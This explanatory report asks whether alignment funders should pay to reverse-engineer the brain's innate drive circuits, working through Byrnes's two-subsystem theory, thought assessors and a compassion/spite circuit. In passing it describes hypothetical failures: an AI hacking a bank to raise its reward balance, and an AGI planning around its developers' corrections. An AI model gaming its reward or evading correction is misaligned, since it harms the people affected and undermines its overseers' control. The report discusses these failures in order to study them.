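# Is reverse-engineering the brain's drive circuits a worthwhile investment in AI alignment?

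## The proposal and the ideas behind it

Drive circuits are sets of neurons, mostly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, that produce innate drives such as hunger, thirst and the urge for company. Neuroscientists have long studied them for medical and scientific reasons. Over the past decade, a few researchers have also suggested that understanding how the brain produces compassion, or the wish to be liked, might allow people to build something similar into the goals of a future AI. The question is whether money meant for AI alignment should fund this research when it could instead fund work on existing AI systems.

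### Alignment and reward

Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers and other people intend. The proposal centres on a theory by Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), he defines alignment more narrowly, as the technical problem of building an AI that really has the motivations its designers intend, whatever those are. He worries about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do the full range of human intellectual work.

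Reinforcement learning is one way to give a machine a goal. The program acts, receives a number that measures how good the outcome was, and adjusts itself to collect a higher total over time. The rule that produces the number is called the reward function. For a board game, it can be as simple as one point for a win and nothing otherwise. In AI, an engineer writes this rule. To explain where reward comes from in animals, *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points to theories that derive it from the body's need to keep essential variables, such as temperature, within survivable bounds.

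A reward function that looks sensible can go badly wrong. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety: Two subsystems* (2022, revised 2026), Byrnes imagines an AI whose reward is the balance of a bank account. He expects the AI would please its owner for a while, then become clever enough to find that borrowing money or hacking the bank's website also raises the balance.

By contrast, developers make a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind today's chatbots, by training a neural network to predict human text and then adjusting it with further training, which may include reinforcement learning. An LLM therefore gets much of its behaviour from imitating people, which greatly affects whether studying drive circuits could help align it.

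### Two subsystems

The hypothalamus is an almond-sized structure at the base of the brain. The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord. Neuroscientists call both subcortical because they lie beneath the cortex, the folded outer sheet that handles most complex thought.

Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems by how they get their contents. He claims that more than 90 per cent of the brain by volume learns from scratch, meaning that its outputs are close to random early in life and become useful through experience. He calls this part the Learning Subsystem, and it includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. He calls the rest, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, the Steering Subsystem, and he holds that the genome largely specifies it. He compares its contents to business logic in software, such as the code that decides which form to attach to a Californian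 tax return.

In Byrnes's account, for example, the Steering Subsystem in effect contains a rule that when the body is short of food, it should produce the sensation of hunger, start rewarding the cortex for getting food, reduce fertility and growth, and dull pain. The rule includes nothing about refrigerators or money. A child learns about those with the cortex, and because eating while hungry brings reward, the child comes to want the things that lead to food. An adult who sets an alarm to reach the bakery before the bread sells out is pursuing a goal that no gene describes but that still stems from the innate rule.

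The same scheme is meant to explain why a squirrel's cortex ends up good at squirrel things. Its learning machinery resembles the human kind, but its brainstem hands out reward for burying nuts, where a human brainstem might hand out reward for social status. (Byrnes admits that this is oversimplified.)

The Steering Subsystem also needs its own sensory processing. A mouse runs when a dark shape, which is often a bird, expands overhead. Byrnes argues that the genome could not attach this reflex to the visual cortex, because the cortex learns from scratch and the genome can't specify which of its neurons will come to represent dark shapes. The reflex instead uses the superior colliculus, a separate visual system in the brainstem. Such a system can't detect the triggers for shame or friendship, which are learned concepts, so for those Byrnes relies on learned predictors that he calls thought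 assessors.

The core claim is that the Steering Subsystem sets what the Learning Subsystem learns to want. Byrnes allows no exceptions, and says that even compassion and the love of justice come from the hypothalamus and brainstem, as hunger does, though by a longer path. One of his arguments, in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, concerns MuZero, a game-playing program that learns a model of its game and plans with it. If its reward were always zero, it would make random moves forever and never start fighting for justice. The argument is fair for learners of this type, which do need some source of reward, but it does not show that the hypothalamus and brainstem are the only source in humans.

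Other researchers would reject the division itself. Byrnes names the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly as a likely ally, and the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, whose tradition holds that the mind contains innate specialised modules, as likely opponents. If they are right about the cortex, some of the mechanisms behind human kindness may be there, and even a perfect account of the hypothalamus would miss them. Byrnes also concedes that his division resembles the "triune brain", a discredited theory that stacked a newer brain on top of a reptilian one, but he thinks the earliest vertebrates already had simple forms of both parts half a billion years ago.

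Byrnes argues that a charity or government should pay for this research because AI companies can build AGI without it. He suggests that any general intelligence may need a few innate drives, such as curiosity and perhaps a pull towards human language. But he considers social instincts dispensable, meaning the drives and reactions that underlie compassion, spite, friendship and norm-following. His evidence is high-functioning sociopaths, who can plan, do science and answer questions about ethics correctly while caring little about ethics. A developer in a hurry would therefore skip the social instincts and use whatever reward gets results. The reasoning is good, but it assumes that the AGI will have a reward function for somebody to write.

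### Where the idea came from

Most of the ideas behind the proposal appear in two papers from 2016. In one of them, *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) proposed that human values break down into values common to all mammals, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural change. For the mammalian part, they used Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven's list of seven emotional systems rooted largely below the cortex: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. Sarma and Hay envisioned an AI that learns what people value by watching them. If it started from a rough mammalian model of those values, it could learn from fewer examples and do less damage while learning. They were vaguer about whether the AI should have such drives itself, though they do write of "mammalian values merged with AI cognition". The list includes rage as well as care, so anyone who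 wanted to copy the systems would have to choose among them.

Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, approached the question from machine learning. A cost function is a measure of error that training reduces, and AI researchers mostly used one simple cost function for a whole network. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording guessed that the brain uses many, which differ between areas and change as the animal grows up. For example, an area for recognising faces might first train on a crude built-in cue, two dots above a line, and later train on subtler signals connected with social reward. They also suggested that evolution separated the cost functions from the general learning machinery, so that a genetic change could alter what one area learns without disturbing how the whole cortex learns.

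Marblestone and colleagues' cost functions are a broader class than Byrnes's innate drives. They distinguished the signals that train particular circuits from the animal's overall reward, and they did not think of the brain as one big reinforcement learner. They also hoped that the work would improve machine learning, so part of its original attraction was more capable AI, which a funder worried about dangerous AI should consider.

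Byrnes turned these themes into a safety plan in a series of posts that he began in 2022. The plan is to work out the innate drives behind human social and moral intuitions, edit them, and install the result in an AGI. In *Reward Function Design: a starter pack* he calls human social instincts an apparent existence proof that a reward function can produce agents that don't ruthlessly seek power, since people are reinforcement learners of a sort and most of them don't. His year-end review, *My AGI safety research* (2025), presents the idea as one of two "sketchy plans".

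*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) is a long roadmap, written partly for funders, that compares eight ways neuroscience might make AI safer. One is to infer the brain's loss functions (another name for cost functions) and reward functions, keep the useful ones and discard those behind aggression or power-seeking. The roadmap summarises Byrnes's programme but does not evaluate it separately, because it overlaps with the other approaches. Mineault and colleagues consider the general approach promising but hard, because a brain's reward has many components, weakens as needs are met and changes over a lifetime. They also found surprisingly little literature on how the brain encodes such rewards, and social rewards are among the least understood.

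In 2025 Adam Marblestone, who by then ran the research organisation Convergent Research, brought the idea to a wider public with an essay in the magazine Asterisk and a podcast interview, Patel (2025), *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. He argues that AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but neglected training signals, where evolution may have stored much of its complexity. He acknowledges in writing that Byrnes's model has little bearing on AI safety if LLMs turn out to be enough for AGI, and that even fully understanding how the human brain is steered might not help with steering a superintelligence.

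Marblestone wrote or co-wrote the 2016 paper, the roadmap and the essay, and the essay draws heavily on Byrnes's work. Fewer people have therefore arrived at the idea independently than there are publications about it.

### What a grant could buy

"Reverse-engineering the drive circuits" covers at least four kinds of work, and a funder could reasonably pay for one and refuse the others.

The cheapest approach is to build theory from existing literature. Byrnes described such a project, on human social instincts, as his main research in *My AGI safety research—2024 review, ’25 plans* (2024), and it requires little money beyond a salary. Marblestone told Patel that academic incentives work against this kind of synthesis because it suggests no obvious next experiment and gives a graduate student nothing to publish, which is a decent argument for philanthropic funding. However, Byrnes reports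 in his 2025 review that, after sketching how compassion and norm-following might work in the brain, he sensed diminishing returns from more neuroscience and spent the year working directly on alignment. Somebody also eventually has to test the theory on an animal, since reading can't settle everything.

Laboratory work on single circuits can show what particular neurons do, but it is expensive and moves at the speed of animal experiments. Marblestone's Asterisk essay cites Catherine Dulac's group at Harvard, which identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that help make isolation unpleasant and drive the animal to seek company. To get from such findings to a formula for reward, Mineault and colleagues suggest tracing the wiring that leads to dopamine neurons, or working backwards from the signals those neurons send when an outcome is better or worse than expected. A third option is to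 infer the reward from behaviour. Marblestone connects the brain's steering circuits with addiction, obsessive-compulsive disorder and depression, so medical funders have their own reasons to pay for this research, and the risk is that alignment money would merely replace theirs.

Whole-brain mapping is the slowest and most expensive option. It produces a connectome, a map of neurons and the synapses (connections) between them. Scientists have one for the fruit fly's brain, but as of 2024 they had none for any mammal, according to Mineault and colleagues. Marblestone thinks testing Byrnes's theory without a better map would be "something of a fishing expedition". He wants mapping megaprojects, but expects results to take more than a few years even with them. A whole-brain map would also include the Learning Subsystem, so the money would pay for knowledge of how brains become intelligent as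 well as what they want.

Finally, a funder could pay for the design of AI reward functions instead of animal research. Byrnes proposed this in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025). In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he complains that reinforcement learning researchers have always cared more about how to maximise a reward than about what it should be. He rates the programme four stars out of five, and five where it concentrates on ideas that bear on alignment. The work needs programmers and computers, and a small experiment could give an answer far sooner than a mouse study. However, Byrnes warns that the usual cycle of training an agent, watching it and correcting the reward will fail once an agent can plan around the correction, and an experiment on a toy agent can't test for that. Better reward functions can also make agents more capable. For example, a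 curiosity drive helped reinforcement learners beat an Atari game that they had previously failed to beat.

Whether any of the four deserves alignment money depends on these questions:

1. Can anyone translate the logic of a drive circuit into a reward function that works in a machine with no body and very different concepts?
2. How much do neuroscientists already know about these circuits, and how long does it take to decode one?
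3. What would a sufficiently detailed brain map cost, and would it arrive before AGI does?
4. Will the first dangerously capable AI learn and plan as a brain does, with an explicit reward function?
5. If it grows out of LLMs instead, does training on human text already supply whatever the drives would have added?
6. Would human-like drives keep an AI safe once it is much more powerful than any human?
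7. Would the research help someone to build brain-like AGI sooner?
8. How does the expected value of a grant compare with that of other alignment work at the same price?

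## How an innate drive could become an AI's reward function

To turn a drive circuit into a reward function, an engineer first has to know how the circuit responds to things it cannot represent. In his Asterisk essay, Marblestone imagines making a mistake in front of a scientist whose work he admires. He would feel ashamed, and on Byrnes's theory the shame comes largely from a negative reward that the Steering Subsystem sends. But the Steering Subsystem has no representation of a scientist or of admiration, because Marblestone learned both concepts with his cortex.

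The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad coined the term "symbol grounding problem" for the question of how the symbols in a thinking system connect to things in the world. Byrnes uses the term for the narrower question of how learned concepts trigger innate reactions. The genome can't wire the right neurons to the right drive in advance, because those neurons get their meaning only after birth. Learning alone explains little, because a learning algorithm needs some signal that shows when it was right. Rough anatomy also carries too little information. The genome can route sound to one area and sight to another, but hearing that Xiu finds you attractive involves the same areas as hearing that Fang does, even though the two might produce very different feelings.

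Byrnes accepts that a critic could conclude instead that the problem has no solution and that the cortex therefore does not learn from scratch, but he thinks he has a solution.

### Thought assessors

A thought assessor is a small learning circuit between the two subsystems. It takes input from neurons in the learned world model and learns to predict one innate signal in the Steering Subsystem, such as the signal that raises the heart rate. It then sends its prediction back to the Steering Subsystem. Machine learning engineers would call this supervised learning, with the innate signal as the label.

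The assessor sends the Steering Subsystem a number along a connection whose meaning the genome fixed in advance, such as "goosebumps are about to be appropriate", so it doesn't have to transmit the concept of a spider or a scientist. Marblestone reports that Byrnes expects hundreds or thousands of these assessors. One predicts valence, roughly how good or bad a thought is overall, and others predict particular reactions such as crying or running away. Byrnes guesses that most of the assessors involved in social instincts are in the amygdala and two neighbouring areas, the lateral septum and part of the nucleus accumbens.

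A simple learning rule shows the idea:

change in weight = learning rate × (innate signal − prediction) × input

Each weight is the strength of the connection from one concept to the assessor, and the prediction is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its weight. This is a textbook simplification, because real neurons have far more inputs and complicated timing. Byrnes does not commit to an exact formula.

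Suppose an assessor for alarm receives two inputs, the concepts "spider" and "basement". Each input is 1 when the person is thinking of that concept and 0 otherwise. The innate alarm signal is 1 when the brainstem's crude visual detector picks up a scuttling shape. The learning rate is 0.5 and both weights start at zero. These numbers are invented.

| What happens | Prediction | Innate signal | New spider weight | New basement weight |
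|---|---|---|---|---|
| A spider runs across the basement floor | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A trip to the basement, no spider | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| A spider runs across the garden path | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| A trip to the basement, no spider | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.125 |

On the second line, the basement weight changes by 0.5 × (0 − 0.5) × 1 = −0.25, while the spider weight doesn't change because its input was zero. After four events, the assessor's weights mostly link alarm to spiders rather than basements. If a friend now says there is a spider on your back, the assessor predicts 0.75, even though the brainstem's detector has detected nothing.

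One reader objected to Byrnes that this rule would make people afraid of whatever else they had in mind at the time, yet someone who sees a spider land on an old exercise bike doesn't become afraid of exercise bikes. Byrnes replied that the person does acquire a little fear of the bike, usually too little to notice, and that it wears off when later bikes turn out to be harmless. The same happens with the basement in the table.

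A harder problem arises when the friend gives the warning and no spider is visible. The innate signal is then 0, so the rule would cut the spider weight from 0.75 to 0.375, and a few more warnings would wipe out the fear. Byrnes proposes that the Steering Subsystem sometimes uses the assessor's prediction as its own signal. The error is then zero, so the weight stays at 0.75, and the prediction produces a real alarm with a negative reward. An engineer would have to specify when this deferral happens, and a mistake would produce either an agent that forgets its drives or one that frightens itself indefinitely.

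Deferral also makes the brain's reward function very different from a typical AI reward function. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of someone who puzzles over a remark for an hour and then realises that it was a compliment. The reward comes with the realisation, when nothing in the outside world has changed. The usual kind of AI reward function would give no reward then, because it scores events in the environment. If brains worked like that, shutting your eyes would make a spider stop being bad, and you would soon learn to do it.

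A reward function modelled on the brain's has to take the agent's own thoughts as an input, which gives the agent an obvious way to cheat by thinking pleasant thoughts. Byrnes argues that the world model learns by predicting what will happen, not by collecting reward, so people can't simply decide to believe that an unhappy friend is happy. He concedes that people sometimes convince themselves anyway, through motivated reasoning.

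### Laughter as an easy case

Byrnes tried his method on laughter before trying it on compassion. *A Theory of Laughter* (2023, revised 2024) proposes that a person laughs when the hypothalamus and brainstem receive some evidence that a situation is high-stakes and, at the same time, stronger evidence that it is low-stakes. "Evidence" here means innate signals, such as those that speed up or slow down the heart, and has little to do with what the person consciously believes.

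The rule fits a common evolutionary account of laughter. Young animals play-fight as practice for real fights, and they need a signal that keeps the practice from turning serious. Dogs signal play by bowing. Rats chirp at about 50 kHz when they play or when a scientist tickles them, and *"Laughing" rats and the evolutionary antecedents of human joy?* (2003) suggests that this sound may resemble primitive human laughter.

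Tickling is the simplest human example. An unexpected touch on the neck, where an enemy could do serious harm, startles you, while the company of trusted friends is evidence that you're safe. You can't tickle yourself because your own movements don't startle you. If the tickling gets too intense, the startle outweighs the evidence of safety and you push the hand away.

The circuit's response to jokes depends on the thought assessors. Byrnes suggests that a joke makes the listener flip between an alarming reading and a harmless one. A person can switch thoughts several times a second, but bodily arousal takes a second or two to fade, so the signals from both readings overlap and the circuit fires. The same innate rule could cover both peekaboo and a joke about a dead hunter, because the assessors have learned what counts as alarming to an adult.

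The rule is short enough to program in an afternoon, which is the attraction of the approach. The evidence for it is mostly that it fits everyday experience, and it is easily adjusted to keep that fit. The original version had a third condition, that the person must be in a social situation, partly because the psychologist Robert Provine had found that people laugh about thirty times less when alone. Byrnes dropped the condition after he realised that, combined with his later ideas about autism, it implied that autistic people should never laugh. The change was sensible, but the theory had seemed to fit everyday experience before it too.

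Byrnes expects critics to accuse him of special pleading when he explains away counterexamples, and calls the charge "Totally fair". A reader of *A Theory of Laughter* commented that making up a joke felt like looking for tension between two interpretations, and that it did not involve danger or safety, though it perhaps involved bodily arousal. Byrnes searched the literature for the neurons that carry out the rule and did not find them.

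Byrnes describes laughter as a warm-up. A laughter circuit would not make an AI safe, and he remarks that an AGI with one might laugh while it murdered him and his family.

### The compassion/spite circuit

Compassion raises a problem that laughter doesn't, because it requires a signal that somebody else is in distress. An assessor trained on your own distress predicts your own distress, and the genome can't label another person's feelings. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (first published in 2024 and substantially rewritten in May 2026), Byrnes proposes that the brain uses an assessor trained on your own feelings and reads its output when your attention is on someone else.

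Suppose that you meet an acquaintance called Zoe. In the current version of the theory, the circuit works like this:

1. Long before the meeting, whenever you were paying attention to your own body, an assessor learned which concepts in your world model go with the innate signal for pleasure. Its learning rate was zero at all other times. Byrnes calls this kind of assessor an "interoceptive concept finder", interoception being the sense of your own bodily state.
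2. Zoe walks up. Innate detectors for faces, voices or touch set off what Byrnes calls the social attention reflex, which pulls your attention towards Zoe and, for a fraction of a second, away from your own body.
3. During that fraction of a second, the feeling-related concepts in your cortex no longer have to match how you feel. They settle into whatever best fits the scene. Zoe is smiling, and you know from your own life that smiles go with pleasure, so the concept of pleasure becomes weakly active.
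4. The concept finder responds to that concept as it always does. A gate that opens only during the reflex passes the result to the Steering Subsystem, where it serves as a sign that another person seems to be feeling pleasure.
5. The Steering Subsystem converts the sign into a reward for you, which may be positive or negative.

Byrnes calls the brief association in the middle of this process a "transient empathetic simulation", though he thinks even that name is too strong, because your world model only has to connect Zoe with a feeling. You don't have to take her perspective or share her mood. The theory also implies that social instincts can respond directly to what people seem to feel, but not to what they see or think. For example, the Steering Subsystem can't respond directly to your inference that Zoe is looking at a saxophone.

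The zero learning rate keeps your response to Zoe's smile from fading. Suppose the weight from the concept of pleasure to the assessor is 0.8, and her smile activates the concept at half strength, giving a reading of 0.4. You feel nothing in particular yourself, so the innate signal is 0. At a learning rate of 0.5, the weight would change by 0.5 × (0 − 0.4) × 0.5 = −0.1. After ten such smiles it would have dropped from 0.8 to about 0.21, and her smile would affect you much less. At a learning rate of zero, the weight stays at 0.8.

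Two more quantities settle what the reward will be. One is a friend-or-enemy parameter. If it is positive, Zoe's pleasure is rewarding to you and her displeasure is unpleasant, which is compassion. If it is negative, the signs flip, and you get spite and schadenfreude. The other is a short burst of bodily arousal, which measures how much the encounter matters to you. In simplified form:

reward = friend-or-enemy × arousal × the other person's apparent feeling

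Say that your neighbour and your boss both look unhappy, at −0.5, and that you regard both as friends, at +0.8. Meetings with your boss matter more, so the arousal is 0.9 for the boss and 0.3 for the neighbour. The rewards are −0.36 and −0.12. A rival at −0.8 with the same arousal as your boss would give +0.36, and you would enjoy the rival's bad day. (Again, these are invented numbers.)

Byrnes explains much less about how the brain decides who is a friend. He suggests that people drift towards the friendly end of the scale if good things happen around them, and that many other innate circuits, which he leaves for later work, probably contribute. That is a serious gap for anyone who wants to write the code, because whether the drive produces kindness or cruelty depends on where a person falls on this scale.

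Some researchers doubt that the brain needs a special circuit for empathy. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy arises naturally when a brain learns to predict its own rewards, because it will apply the same predictions to others in similar situations. Byrnes responds in *Against empathy-by-default* that being in pain and seeing someone in pain are not very similar, and that brains easily attach different feelings to things that resemble each other, such as tofu and feta. In the smile calculation, the borrowed feeling fades if learning continues at full speed, which supports Byrnes. But it fades more slowly at lower learning rates, and nobody has measured the rate in the relevant neurons. If Millidge is right, a future AI might acquire some empathy without anyone reverse-engineering the hypothalamus, which would weaken the case for funding that work.

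Byrnes regards the division of the brain and the existence of innate detectors as solid, feels "pretty good" about the attention mechanism, and calls the specific circuits speculative and oversimplified at best. In the May 2026 changelog, he says he removed errors and muddled thinking from the central sections, one of which had confused even him when he reread it. A funder would therefore be supporting a theory whose main parts are still changing.

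### Four kinds of reward

Byrnes concludes that his circuit for compassion and spite would, on its own, also make people want others to like and admire them. The social attention reflex fires most often when somebody is talking to you or looking at you, and at those moments the other person is usually thinking about you. A reward for Zoe's pleasure therefore becomes, in large part, a reward for Zoe being pleased with you.

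*Social drives 1* sorts the circuit's output accordingly:

| | The other person is not thinking about you | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: you want them happy | Approval Reward: you want them to think well of you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight |

A single circuit produces the reward in all four of these groups of situations. How much reward a person gets from each group depends partly on the life they lead. Byrnes imagines a woman called Phoebe who barely reacts to people in the corner of her eye but reacts strongly to eye contact. Her circuit would fire mainly when people were thinking about her, so she would grow up caring a lot about admiration and less about other people's welfare.

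Byrnes attributes much of status-seeking and norm-following to Approval Reward. He also uses it to explain why people help a suffering friend when they could look away. Sympathy Reward alone makes suffering unpleasant to think about, and the easiest way to escape that feeling is to think about something else. But Approval Reward makes it pleasant to be visibly kind, because people admire kindness.

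Readers have raised feelings that are awkward for Byrnes's theory. Some people feel compassion for a wounded enemy soldier, guilt about things nobody will ever discover, or indebtedness after a favour without any wish to be admired. Byrnes thinks the friend-or-enemy parameter can flip within a second or two as attention moves from one aspect of a person to another, so that Genghis Khan can be a monster in the first half of a sentence and a talented leader in the second. On guilt, he suggests that people can believe an act is safely hidden while part of them still reacts as if someone might find out. After getting several such answers, one reader said he could no longer tell whether they came from one consistent model or were plausible additions.

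In a comment on *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes's companion piece on Approval Reward, another reader pointed out that the wish for approval can keep a norm going once people enforce it, but doesn't explain how enforcement started. Byrnes then proposed a two-step account in which the pattern first arises from non-social causes.

He admits the danger of telling stories after the fact, but doubts that psychology experiments would help, since he finds he could explain either result. He says he almost never has two plausible hypotheses for an experiment to choose between, and that finding even one that fits everything is hard enough. He may well be right, but then ordinary behavioural evidence will not settle much, and confidence in the theory has to come from finding the neurons or from building the mechanism and watching what it does.

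### What the code might look like

Byrnes draws the compassion/spite circuit as a set of diagrams. In pseudocode, it would look roughly like this, where "thought" is the current state of the AI's world model:

```
 1  several times a second:
 2      person = person_detector(senses) or person_predictor(thought)
 3      if no person:
 4          if attending to own state:
 5              train(feeling_reader, input=thought, target=own_pleasure)
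 6          social_reward = 0
 7      else:
 8          thought = settle(thought, ignoring=own_state)
 9          other_feeling = feeling_reader(thought)    # no training here
10          friend = friend_or_enemy(thought)          # from -1 to +1
11          stakes = arousal(thought, senses)          # from 0 to 1
12          social_reward = friend * stakes * other_feeling
13      reward = basic_drives(own_state) + social_reward
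```

Line 2 has the strongest support, because nearly all animals have innate behaviours, such as mating and parenting, that they direct at their own species. The training step on line 5 is ordinary supervised learning, but the condition on line 4 is conjecture. Line 8, the moment of detachment from one's own feelings, is also conjecture. Byrnes does not know which neurons carry it out and mentions acetylcholine and serotonin as possibilities. Line 10 is a placeholder for a function that nobody has written. The multiplication on line 12 is a guess about the form of the rule, and Byrnes suspects that very high arousal can be unpleasant regardless of anything else. Line 13 leaves out the other social drives he expects to exist, including love, loneliness, play and a drive to be feared.

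Writing the circuit as a program shows that some parts are easier to edit than others. A developer who wanted an AI without spite could set line 10 permanently to +1, which would remove both Schadenfreude Reward and Provocation Reward, although it's unclear whether an AI that treats everyone as a friend would be safe. Removing the desire for approval while keeping sympathy is much harder, because no line computes whether the other person is thinking about the AI. The developer would have to invent a detector for this, which the brain, on this theory, doesn't have.

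The most troublesome variable is `own_pleasure` on line 5. A person's brain learns to recognise other people's feelings from that person's own, so the method works only for feelings the person has. An AI with no body and no pain signal would have nothing from which to learn to recognise human pain. Developers could give it artificial versions of human internal signals, but they would then have to decide which ones matter and hope that the AI's concept of its own "pain" generalised to human pain.

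Alternatively, developers could avoid the problem by inspecting the AI directly. The genome has to use its roundabout method because it can't inspect a brain and label the neurons that mean "Zoe is unhappy". Byrnes compares the interoceptive concept finder to a linear probe, a simple tool that researchers already use to find concepts inside a neural network. A developer could train such a probe on examples that people had labelled, and line 5 would then need no feelings. This would make the details of the brain's solution less valuable, though the developer would still want to know what to do with the probe's output, which lines 8 to 12 cover. One advantage of the brain's method is that its training data never run out, whereas human labels cover only the situations that the labellers thought of.

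### From a paper to a developer's code

Byrnes imagines this work reaching a real AI through developers who are building AGI that learns by reinforcement, as the brain does. They will choose the reward function in its source code by trial and error until the AI becomes able to plan around their corrections. If they notice the danger in time, they may search the literature for a reward function that still works on such an AI. Byrnes wants them to find one there, with a clear explanation and a description of the training it needs.

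This path requires no law and no cooperation from today's AI companies, but every step has to happen. The AI must have a slot for such a reward function. The developers must notice the danger while they can still act, and they must be willing to spend time on a reward function that may make the product worse in the short run. Byrnes doubts that profit-seeking companies will face immediate economic pressure to do the most important alignment research. A funder could improve the odds a little by paying for working code and for contact with the people who build reinforcement learners, since a developer in a hurry is more likely to copy a tested program than to work through a 26-page preprint about the hypothalamus.

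The literature doesn't yet contain the reward function a developer would be looking for. At the end of 2025, Byrnes wrote that he did not know what would happen if someone built an AGI with something like human social instincts, and he listed that question among his next steps. His plan for 2026 included pseudocode for reward functions together with training environments, and a way to find out in advance which parts can be tested.

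### Where the route can break

The proposed circuit might be wrong. Byrnes finds it elegant that one circuit explains compassion, blame-avoidance and norm-following, but he points out that evolution could just as well have produced several. Simpler mechanisms might also explain the results of animal experiments. For example, rats will free a trapped companion, but Byrnes notes that they might do this only because they have an innate reward for hearing a happy squeak.

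If the code makes an AI care about people, it doesn't matter whether the brain does it the same way. But Byrnes's existence proof covers only the reward function that people actually have, so code that implements a different circuit is just one more untested idea about how to make an AI behave.

Developers might also get the circuit right but the learning algorithm around it wrong. The theory assumes a mind that attends to roughly one thing at a time. Your concept finder picks up Zoe's feelings, rather than those of everyone in the room, because you are thinking about Zoe for that fraction of a second. An AI that considered fifty people in parallel would get a blend of their feelings with no indication of whose they were, so it couldn't apply the friend-or-enemy parameter to any particular person. The theory also assumes that desires keep updating from reward throughout life. If an AI stopped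 learning when its developers released it, the reward function would shape its training but have no effect afterward.

An AI that never stops learning has the opposite problem, because its concepts may change. Goslings imprint on their mother between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, and Byrnes models this as a thought assessor that trains during those hours and then freezes. One reader pointed out that if the gosling's concepts keep changing, a frozen assessor will gradually start responding to the wrong thing. Byrnes considered letting the assessor retrain whenever it was already 95 per cent confident, which he thought might work or might gradually train it to detect patterns in noise. He also suspects that drift is a smaller problem in brains than in artificial networks, since adults can still make sense of memories from decades earlier. The same may not hold for an AGI that rebuilt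 its world model every few weeks.

Finally, developers might get the reward function right but fail to give the AI the upbringing it needs. Phoebe's case shows that the same reward function can lead to different characters depending on which situations trigger it. Human children spend years among people who smile, complain, forgive and hold grudges, and who have roughly equal power. A developer would have to supply something comparable, and nobody knows how much of it is necessary. Byrnes says this is probably his biggest concern about the plan. He suspects that human social instincts may have good effects only in an agent that runs at human speed, lives in a human society and faces a balance of power, and that these conditions may have to hold for as long as the agent runs.

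## What is known about drive circuits and how one is decoded

Nobody has found the neurons that would make up Byrnes's compassion/spite circuit. But neuroscientists have traced simpler drives to particular cells in the mouse hypothalamus and counted the kinds of neuron in every part of the mouse brain. A funder can use this work to judge whether the division into two subsystems is plausible and what it takes to decode a single drive.

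### Where the brain keeps its variety

Nearly all brain cells carry the same genes, but each uses only some of them. Single-cell RNA sequencing measures which genes an individual cell is using. A program then groups cells with similar patterns of gene use into clusters, and neuroscientists treat each cluster as a provisional cell type.

Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types in the whole mouse brain*, profiled about 7 million cells, kept the best 4 million measurements and sorted them into 5,322 clusters. To find where each cluster was, they imaged the activity of 500 genes in 59 slices of a mouse brain. Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023), in *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, took tissue from 92 places in 55 mice and found 4,998 clusters. In both atlases, at least 97 per cent of the clusters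 are types of neuron.

Both groups found the most variety in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain. (The brainstem consists of the midbrain and most of the hindbrain.) The cortex and closely related areas have 4 to 15 times the volume of the other major structures, but only an intermediate number of clusters. Yao and colleagues' counts for broad groups of neurons were:

| Group of neurons | Clusters |
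|---|---|
| Excitatory neurons of the cortex, hippocampus and olfactory areas | 517 |
| Inhibitory neurons of the cortex, striatum and nearby areas | 1,051 |
| Excitatory neurons of the thalamus and habenula | 148 |
| Neurons of the hypothalamus and extended amygdala | 1,404 |
| Excitatory, serotonin and dopamine neurons of the midbrain and hindbrain | 1,431 |
| Inhibitory neurons of the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum | 1,040 |

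Some clusters count in two rows, so the rows add up to more than the total.

Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, explain this pattern with Byrnes's two subsystems. They compared the number of neurons in each region of the mouse brain with the number of cell types there, and they propose that each subsystem follows its own power law:

number of types = constant × (number of neurons)^exponent

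The exponent is below 1 for the Learning Subsystem and above 1 for the Steering Subsystem. If the exponents were 0.2 and 1.2 (invented values), a region with ten times as many neurons would have about 1.6 times as many types in the Learning Subsystem and about 16 times as many in the Steering Subsystem. Chen and Macosko reason that a learning region grows by repeating the same unit, as engineers enlarge a neural network by adding more of the same layers, while a steering region grows by adding special-purpose parts. Swallowing, for example, depends on a brainstem circuit that activates dozens of muscles in the right order while monitoring breathing and the contents of the mouth and stomach.

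The cell counts in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, are independent of Byrnes, but their interpretation is not. In the acknowledgements, Chen and Macosko thank him for inspiring the subsystem concept and helping with the writing. They also co-authored Langlieb and colleagues' atlas, which Marblestone cites in Asterisk as support for Byrnes.

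The counts have other possible explanations. Swallowing uses a complicated innate circuit but isn't a drive, and the brainstem also controls breathing, posture and heart rate. A brain could need thousands of cell types for jobs like these and still have a fairly simple reward function. The atlases don't show how many of the clusters influence reward.

Some of the variety may also reflect how the brain develops in the embryo. Yao and colleagues found that transcription factors, which help lay out the embryonic brain's regions, separate the clusters better than other kinds of gene. Clusters that are close together also tend to be similar. The hypothalamus and brainstem consist of many small, distinct nuclei, so a neuron there may have an unusual genetic signature because of where it formed, regardless of what it does. Clusters in these regions differ from one another in fewer genes than cortical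 clusters do, and a single cortical area often contains more types than a single hypothalamic nucleus.

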